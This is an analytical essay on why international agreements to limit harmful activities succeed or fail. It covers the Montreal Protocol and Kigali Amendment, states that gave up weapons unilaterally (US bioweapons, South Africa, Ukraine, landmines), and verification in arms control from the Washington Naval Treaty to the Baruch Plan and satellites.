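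The economist Scott Barrett has spent much of his career studying why this worked. Protecting the ozone layer looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own. Trade measures change these incentives. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game like the stag hunt.

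A simplified example shows how the switch happens. Suppose there are 101 countries. Cutting CFCs costs a country 21 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each gets 101 for a cost of 21. But a country gains only 1 from its own cut, so it is 20 better off not cutting, however many others do.

Now suppose that trade with each partner is worth 1, and that members refuse to trade with outsiders. If m of the other 100 countries are members, an outsider loses m in trade, while a member loses 100 − m. Joining pays if

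−20 − (100 − m) > −m,

which simplifies to m > 60. With fewer than 60 members, each country prefers to stay out, and with more than 60, each prefers to join. Both extremes are stable, so the task is to get past the tipping point. The Protocol's entry threshold helped, because a country could ratify early without making cuts or losing trade until enough others had done the same. The fund helped too. If it pays 16 of the 20 that joining costs, the tipping point drops from 60 members to 52. But if trade with each partner is worth only 0.1, the formula gives a tipping point of 150, which 100 other countries can never reach.

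If every country joins, members never have to carry out their threat to restrict trade with outsiders. This is roughly what happened, since every country eventually ratified the Protocol. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank with each new member until staying out made little sense. The threat was believable partly because it covered a narrow group of products. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that the approach would transfer easily to carbon dioxide, where trade restrictions strong enough to work might be neither credible nor legitimate.

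The EPA's 1988 estimates suggest that the United States was never in a prisoner's dilemma, because it had reason to act whatever other countries did. The EPA estimated that the Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, many among people not yet born. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. The value of lives saved generations later is highly uncertain, but even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the cost. The treaty's incentives mattered more for countries that expected less benefit or found the switch harder to afford, and for companies that feared foreign competitors.

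### What happened to the ozone layer

By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty covers, according to its Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs last for decades or centuries. In the stratosphere over Antarctica, the level of these substances peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared.

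Scientists assess the ozone layer every four years for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their 2022 assessment, the latest published in full, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually strong ring of polar winds held the cold air together. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the NASA scientist Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

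Without the Montreal Protocol, the damage would probably have been much worse. CFC production was growing by several percent a year in the mid-1980s, and the EPA projected in its fact sheet *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* that unchecked emissions would destroy at least 20 percent of the ozone over the middle latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live. Some companies would have moved to substitutes anyway, but DuPont had abandoned its own research on them when the threat of regulation faded. The evidence that the Protocol changed behaviour is therefore much stronger than it is for the SALT agreements. The Protocol is also an exception to the poor record that Hoffman and colleagues found for environmental treaties, perhaps partly because trade sanctions help enforce it.

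### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had agreed to end nearly all production by 2010 and reported that they had done so. But monitoring stations far from any factory showed that from about 2012 the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. In 2018 atmospheric scientists concluded that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, more than leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could explain.

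Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China. Researchers used weather models to trace around half of the worldwide increase, possibly more, to that region, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from an environmental group had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level.

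The lasting damage seems modest. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* calculated that ten years of such production would postpone the end of the ozone hole by a few years. The cheating took about six years to expose, which would be far too slow for a weapon that gives a decisive advantage. It was soon enough here because the harm built up gradually, and because the cheats seem to have been private businesses that their government had little reason to protect. The scientists also didn't need permission to inspect anything, because the gas had blown across the border.

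That method works only where somebody is measuring. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them. Another weakness is that the Protocol exempts substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions from this use are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

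### A second test in Kigali

Many users of CFCs switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the Protocol's members agreed to phase down HFCs as well. Richer countries started in 2019 and are due to cut their use by 85 percent by 2036, while poorer countries have longer. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

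HFC producers in the United States split between those with a replacement to sell and those without one, as would be expected if companies back limits when they have an alternative to sell. In 2015 the EPA moved some HFCs to its list of prohibited substitutes, but a federal appeals court largely rejected the step two years later, as JD Supra recounts. Two HFC makers, Mexichem and Arkema, had brought the case. Honeywell and Chemours, which had both developed a newer group of refrigerants called HFOs, joined it on the EPA's side. Chemours was DuPont's old Freon business, spun off in 2015, and had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs.

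Congress then gave the EPA the power that the court had found missing. Democrats and Republicans both supported the law, and the trade group for air-conditioning makers joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in asking the EPA to use it, Courthouse News reported. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Kigali is only a partly independent test, because it amended a treaty that already had members, a fund and a record of success. But the court case allows a comparison between companies with different products to sell, which DuPont's story alone does not.

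A company with a substitute does not necessarily want the strictest possible limit. According to records described by The Intercept (2018), Chemours executives met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to promote HFOs, and the company also wanted help keeping out refrigerants that were better for the environment. In 1990, DuPont had similarly urged Congress not to ban the first generation of CFC substitutes.

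HFC-23 shows what can happen when complying with a limit gives companies nothing new to sell. The gas is mostly an unwanted by-product of making another refrigerant, and destroying it costs factories money. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable. Yet atmospheric measurements still show considerably more HFC-23 than countries' reports account for. In November 2026, the treaty's members responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging one another to share data voluntarily.

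## States that gave up weapons without waiting for their rivals

The members of the Montreal Protocol cut back together and refused to trade with countries that stayed out. Some governments have given up weapons without that protection and without requiring a rival to do the same, which is called unilateral renunciation. Most of them saw little use for the weapon or had a better one, so they did not think they were in a prisoner's dilemma, where the side that holds back alone gets nothing.

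### Nixon's review of biological weapons

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, and in the 1960s it tested live pathogens over the Pacific on a large scale. President Nixon ended the programme although the country could certainly have continued it. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as having come to fruition by then, after 25 years of effort.

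The Pentagon itself asked for the review that led to the decision. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed it in the spring of 1969, according to summaries of declassified papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. He also wanted officials to drop the term "chemical and biological warfare", which he thought lumped together two separate programmes. Nixon made that change official in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), and the new terminology helped him treat the two differently. On 25 November 1969, a week after the National Security Council discussed the review, he renounced every method of biological warfare and limited research to defensive work such as vaccines. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation and promised only not to use them first.

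Many officials doubted that germs made good weapons, because they take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and may spread to the side that released them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability, but the United States could already deter or answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

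The United States also had a reason to want germ weapons gone everywhere. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that they could become a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. Only a few rich states could afford a nuclear arsenal, so the United States had nothing to gain by perfecting a weapon that poorer states could copy. The worry was reasonable, since the Pentagon had published designs for germ bomblets and Soviet designers appear to have adapted one of theirs almost directly from an American model.

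Nixon's announcement left the status of toxins, the poisons that living things produce, unclear. Officials disagreed about whether toxins, such as the one that causes botulism, counted as biological or chemical weapons. In February 1970 Nixon gave them up too, including any made in a laboratory without an organism.

Ending the biological weapons programme was a real loss for the scientists who had spent their careers on it, but it did little harm to the country's security. Washington could rely on its nuclear weapons, much as DuPont could rely on its substitutes for CFCs. It carried out the decision fairly thoroughly, destroying its stocks within about three years, although a Senate committee discovered in 1975 that a CIA officer had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. A harder test came around 1990, when American leaders learned that the Soviet Union had built an enormous programme of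 its own, but they did not restart theirs. By then, however, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and the United States still had its nuclear weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The United States had opposed the idea in the previous two years, and the Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. Nixon's decision led the United States to support the treaty, and the Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1971. According to University of Maryland slides (2013) about Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet programme, American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's verification provisions and its ban on research.

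Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials found the lack of inspections tolerable because they had already concluded that the weapons were of little military use. The United States had also given up its own biological weapons, so it had little left to offer in exchange for inspections.

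*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet government's decision to expand its biological weapons program to between 1969 and 1971. The government therefore signed a ban that it had already decided to break. Part of the impetus came from scientists. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades in favour of a bogus theory of heredity, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, saw that the military would pay to help biology catch up. He reportedly said that the Party would give nothing for ten new medicines but full support for one weapon. Generals hoped that engineered germs would surprise the Americans. Former weapons scientists also told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they thought China was a target,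 because its population was so much larger.

*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme had five military sites and nearly fifty other institutes and factories. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had fermenters that held 20,000 litres. The scientists developed strains of plague and anthrax that resisted several antibiotics, and they found a way to mass-produce the Marburg virus, which kills most of the people it infects. At Vector, a virus centre with 4,200 employees, only 30 had the clearance to know that the work was for attack.

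The weapons themselves were less impressive. The Soviet military stockpiled only older, unmodified germs, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no clear plan for using them. They suspect that the military had lost control of what it was buying.

Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main Biopreparat institutes, defected to the West. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. The British and American governments protested privately in May 1990, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Moscow issued another denial. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director and later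 a defector himself, recalled that when he delivered the draft reply to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true.

President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia agreed to let British and American experts in. They visited some civilian sites, but Russian negotiators kept them out of the military ones by demanding matching access to American laboratories and arguing over definitions. Vladimir Putin's government later withdrew the admission. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the military institutes were still as closed as they had been in Soviet times.

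### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It completed the first in November 1979 and had six by 1989, with parts for a seventh. Each held 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) explains that the government never planned to use them in battle. If an enemy threatened to invade, South Africa would secretly tell Western governments about the bombs, hoping they would intervene. If that failed, it would announce them publicly or set one off underground.

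President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989 and decided within about two months to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. Engineers began taking the bombs apart in July 1990. They had melted down all the uranium by September 1991, the month South Africa accepted international inspection as a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk did not tell the public about the programme or its dismantling until 24 March 1993.

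By 1989 the bombs had lost most of their purpose. South Africa had built them when it feared a Soviet-backed attack through Angola, where 50,000 Cuban soldiers were stationed. Cuba agreed in December 1988 to bring them home, and the Berlin Wall fell in the same month that de Klerk decided to dismantle the bombs. The weapons also made it harder to end the country's isolation. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) recounts that the foreign minister, Pik Botha, urged the new president to release Nelson Mandela and give up the bomb to improve relations with the world. It adds that de Klerk had always doubted the weapons' value. His own foundation would be expected to present him in a good light, but the dates support its account.

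Babbage, in *White Elephants*, prefers another explanation, that the white minority government wanted to keep the bomb from the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a free election. This would explain why the government destroyed the technical drawings along with the weapons, and why it finished most of that work before it told the ANC or anyone else. But a government that simply wanted to join the treaty with a clean record might have done the same. The government could easily have had both motives, and neither involved giving up a weapon that de Klerk wanted to keep.

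He also kept the uranium, the hardest part of a weapon to make, in the country under inspection. The atomic energy corporation hoped to earn 400 million to 500 million rand from it over ten years by producing medical isotopes. The corporation estimated that the whole weapons programme had cost about 750 million rand, but the ANC doubted that figure because the corporation's budget alone had at one point reached 980 million rand a year.

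South Africa's account was difficult to check. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the treaty's members, arrived in November 1991, it had an official inventory that did not mention any weapons. The Belfer Center notes that the IAEA's September 1992 report did not detect the old programme, although its calculations of how much uranium the plants should have produced showed a slight discrepancy. After de Klerk disclosed the programme, inspectors could ask about it directly. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they went through thousands of the enrichment plant's operating records, traced the uranium from the weapons factory back to storage, and matched numbers on surviving bomb parts against log books. They concluded that the amounts were consistent with what South Africa had declared, but the IAEA warned that such work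 could not provide a categorical assurance.

South Africa has never reversed the decision. But no neighbour has threatened to invade it since, so keeping the limit has required very little sacrifice.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine did face an invasion. When it became independent in 1991, it inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, as well as several thousand smaller ones that went to Russia within months. On paper this was the third-largest arsenal in the world, but Moscow still held the launch codes. Ukraine took administrative command of the forces in 1992 and might have been able to block a launch, but it could not order one.

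Experts disagree about how quickly Ukraine could have gained full control of the weapons. Its excellent missile engineers, some of whom had helped build the missiles, might have bypassed the locks in a year or two. But Ukraine had no plant for making warheads or replacing old ones, and its economy was collapsing. Its long-range missiles were also designed for targets in the United States and were poorly suited to deterring a neighbour. So Ukraine gave up some bargaining power and a chance at a nuclear deterrent, rather than one that already worked.

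Ukraine bargained for compensation. Under an agreement of January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States helped to pay for dismantling the missiles. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to go to the Security Council if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. None of them promised to defend Ukraine by force, and American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to send troops. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

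Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and refused to attend the consultations that Ukraine requested. Putin argued that the change of government in Kyiv had produced a new state, to which Russia had made no such promises. In 2022 Russia invaded on a much larger scale. Britain and the United States sent weapons and imposed sanctions. This went beyond what the memorandum required of them, but many Ukrainians had expected much more.

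Many people concluded that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that it should keep them because only a nuclear deterrent would reliably protect it from Russia. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had pressed Ukraine to disarm when he was president, and that Ukrainians did not believe Russia would have invaded if they had kept the weapons. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, and Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the talks, reply that keeping them was never a simple choice, because Ukraine would have faced sanctions and isolation when it was least able to withstand them, and Russia might have attacked before the weapons were usable.

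Both arguments can be right. Russia would probably have hesitated to invade a country with a working arsenal, but Ukraine might not have survived the years it would have needed to build one. The promises failed because breaking them carried no agreed penalty. That failure is likely to influence the next government asked to disarm, whether or not Ukraine had a choice. Ukraine has kept its own promise not to build a bomb, even during the war.

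### Landmines on Russia's border

Many states gave up anti-personnel landmines even though Russia, China and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, after a campaign by charities that had seen mines maim farmers and children long after wars had ended. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines.

Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty had no hostile neighbour, but a few did. Finland has a land border with Russia of more than 1,300 kilometres and relied on mines to slow an invader, so it stayed out until 2012. Poland joined at about the same time, and each country then destroyed around a million mines. Finland, at least, showed restraint, because it had mines, had a use for them and knew that Russia was keeping its own. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined between 2003 and 2005, but they had few mines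 to give up.

After 2022, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states saw how heavily Russia relied on mines in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend their territory. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Its president, Alexander Stubb, pointed out that Russia was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly.

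Leaving the treaty was easy because a member only has to give six months' notice, unless it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Ukraine, which could not leave while it was fighting, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, though the text does not provide for suspension.

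The mine ban had held for thirteen years in Finland and about twenty in the Baltic states, as long as their governments considered an invasion unlikely. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and warned that weakening the stigma against mines would make it easier for armies elsewhere to use them again. More than 150 other countries also stayed, but most of them don't expect an invasion, so their membership is weak evidence of what they would do if they expected one.

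### Whether a rival follows

A government that disarms first may hope that its rival will feel safer and do the same. This could work in a stag hunt, where each side arms only because it expects the other to. Some Soviet officials thought that their growing nuclear forces made biological weapons unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, but they lost the argument.

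Distrust was one reason. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to the former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme had continued in secret. The KGB's senior officers probably knew this was false, but nobody below them could check.

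American intelligence may have made the distrust worse. From about 1965, double agents fed Moscow false information about which germs the United States was working on. After Nixon's announcement, they also claimed that the United States still had a hidden offensive programme, and the operation stopped only in mid-1971. The University of Maryland slides call this "inconceivably stupid". No available Politburo document mentions the false reports, and no Soviet informant had heard of them, so they may not have mattered.

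Even if the Soviets had fully trusted that the Americans had stopped, they might have continued their own programme, because it could make them the only power with advanced biological weapons, and nobody would be preparing a defence against those weapons. Nixon's decision was also a weak signal that the United States would accept risks for the sake of peace, because he was giving up weapons he considered nearly useless.

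Renunciation seems to have influenced other countries more than the main rival. Nixon's decision made possible a treaty that most of the world eventually joined. South Africa's disarmament removed the main obstacle to a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa, which governments there agreed to in 1996. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons after Ukraine gave up those on its soil, and kept its landmines after Finland destroyed its own. The renouncing states also benefited. South Africa got American nuclear sanctions lifted, and the United States no longer had to pay for weapons it did not expect to use.

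The Soviet leadership eventually decided to destroy its biological stockpile, and the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Kremlin defence official, suggest that it did so because it expected inspections. In November 1986, seventeen years after Nixon's announcement, the Politburo discussed a timetable for destroying the weapons and the machinery that filled them. Negotiators were then working on a separate treaty to ban chemical weapons, which the Politburo expected to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The military won repeated delays, and research on new germs never stopped, but the Soviet Union removed the filling machines and destroyed the stockpile between 1989 and 1991.

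## Arms limits that rivals agreed and could check

The prospect of foreign inspectors apparently persuaded Soviet leaders to destroy their germ weapons, after Nixon's example had failed to do so. Inspection can support a reciprocal limit, which each side keeps only if the other does. Such limits could save rivals a lot of money, since the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Yet for most of history states have armed without agreed limits.

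### Why rivals keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals rarely agree to limit arms because inspections reveal too much. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state could ease that fear by allowing inspections. The problem is that an inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

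In their model, country A watches country B, which could work secretly on a new weapon. Let p be the chance that the work succeeds in a given period, and q the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. As before, d is the weight B gives to the next period. An agreement without inspectors can last if

d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − c.

S is what the two countries together save by not racing or fighting, which is also the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if A detects the work, or if the work succeeds and B reveals the weapon to gain bargaining power. The left side is therefore what B expects to lose by cheating. G, on the right, is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B, and c is the cost of one period of work.

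Suppose d is 0.9, p is 0.1, S is 1.5, G is 6 and c is 0.1. The right side is then 0.44, and the agreement holds if A has at least a 25 percent chance of detecting the work. If B can work twice as fast, so that p is 0.2, A needs about a 66 percent chance.

A may be able to reach the necessary level with spies and satellites. If it can't, B has to admit inspectors, which raises q but may also improve A's prospects in a war. If A's prospects improve too quickly as q rises, no level of inspection suits both sides. If inspectors learned nothing of military value, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon. With perfect inspection, A would see any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than in an open race.

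The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring the country's army bases. Turning that material into a bomb is a small job that soldiers could do at almost any base. The trade-off is also worse for a secretive government, which has more to lose from each visit.

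Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War show how the trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting a regime can contribute to war. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam's life. Saddam had reason to worry because the United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

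Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspection and avoided the war. The tapes are good evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspection. The claim that this would have prevented the war assumes that Washington mainly wanted Iraq to disarm, but a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to invade. Complaints about spying can also be an excuse, and so can offers of inspection. During the Cold War, American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they expected Moscow to refuse and look bad.

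### The Washington Naval Treaty

Battleships were so conspicuous that navies could limit them without inspectors. After the First World War, none of the main naval powers wanted to pay for another naval arms race. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes the pressure on each. The American economy was in a deep recession, and voters had rejected President Wilson's agenda, which included more than fifty major new warships. Britain had the strongest navy but worried about the United States and Japan, which had suffered less in the war and were still building battleships. Japan had chronic economic difficulties and few raw materials. France and Italy had war damage to repair.

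The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the powers to Washington in November 1921 and opened the conference by proposing which ships to scrap. The treaty they signed on 6 February 1922 limited each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) gives these totals. The last column includes unfinished ships.

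| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships to dispose of at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 | 28 |
| **British Empire** | 525,000 | 135,000 | 24 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 | 16, plus 8 not yet begun |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |

Japan could have three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and France and Italy could have about 1.7 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no country could start building one for ten years. Each country had to make the ships it was scrapping unfit for war within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen, though it could convert two into aircraft carriers.

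Japan wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, recounts that the others agreed if the United States could finish two ships more than 90 percent complete and Britain could build two new ones. The treaty also stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from strengthening their bases on many Pacific islands. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Japan accepted its smaller share in return for an American promise not to fortify Guam. Without a strong base there, an American fleet would have had to fight 5,000 miles from the West Coast. Yet Somogyi and Blanton write that Japan bitterly opposed both the ratio and the limits on its expansion in the Pacific.

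The American delegates knew how far Japan would go because they were reading its cables. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a secret codebreaking office in New York, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months, according to the U.S. Army. Japan's delegates asked for seven tons to every American ten and got six. *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (Nedved, 2023) explains that the decrypts had shown they would settle for less than seven. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) describes the intelligence as being of "mixed importance", since some translations arrived after newspapers had printed the news, but credits it with helping to hold Japan to its minimum. The codebreakers probably won the Americans a better ratio, but Tokyo had already decided that it could accept the lower figure.

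The treaty required members to tell one another when they began building a capital ship or carrier and how large it would be, but it did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and journalists could watch the yards. An extra thousand tons might escape notice, but the British Admiralty thought that too little to matter.

The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and any country with conscription could quickly enlarge its army. Only inspectors could have checked such limits, and Britain didn't want them to see how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen so low that the shortage was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers also feared that if inspections revealed Britain's weakness, France would stop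 believing its promise to defend France against Germany.

The treaty did change navies' plans. Thirteen of the American ships on the scrap list were still under construction, and Britain accepted equality with a navy it had always outnumbered. But Congress might have refused to pay for some of the American ships anyway. The ratio probably helped Japan in one respect, because the United States had a far larger economy and could have outbuilt Japan by more than five to three.

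Navies then began competing in the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. It allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and the powers built many to that limit. They tried to agree on further limits in Geneva in 1927, but France and Italy stayed away and the others could not agree. In London in 1930 they limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, also extended the pause on new capital ships until the end of 1936. Navies also turned to aircraft carriers, because they had spare carrier tonnage and half-built hulls to use. Japan converted two such hulls into the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

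Japan openly ended the Washington Naval Treaty by giving the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its leaders no longer accepted a ratio that kept their navy smaller than the American one. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old limit. The limit on battleships had lasted almost fifteen years, and it failed because Japan's aims changed, although the ships were still easy to count.

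### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and could inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only in stages, once the system of control was working.

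Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union, which had few defences besides secrecy, to admit foreigners while American bombs still existed. The United States, under Gromyko's order, would have destroyed its bombs before it could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

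Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. They expected the new authority to have a Western majority, which could then control Soviet industry and decide when the United States had to disarm. Even if the Americans disarmed as promised, they would still know how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have stopped its own work before learning how. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 forum post, describes the offer as inspections in exchange for a "pinky promise" of later disarmament. The Soviet reading was partly right, since President Truman told Baruch not to give up America's bombs before being sure that nobody else could arm against the United States.

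A better timetable probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* notes that Soviet officials put atomic energy last on a long agenda for talks that December. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which covers 1944 to 1951, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes to control a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government can endorse international control in public while expecting its rival to refuse. The United Nations' atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they couldn't work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

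Hughes had faced an easier problem, because three navies had battleships and could scrap them at the same time while watching one another's shipyards. In 1946 only one side had atomic bombs, and neither side could monitor the other from outside its borders.

### What satellites made possible

AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces the first serious efforts at nuclear arms control to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which frightened both the American and Soviet governments. The next year they set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on instruments, because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

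In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers on both sides, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. Eight years later the two governments agreed to a similar freeze in SALT I. By then satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine yards. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

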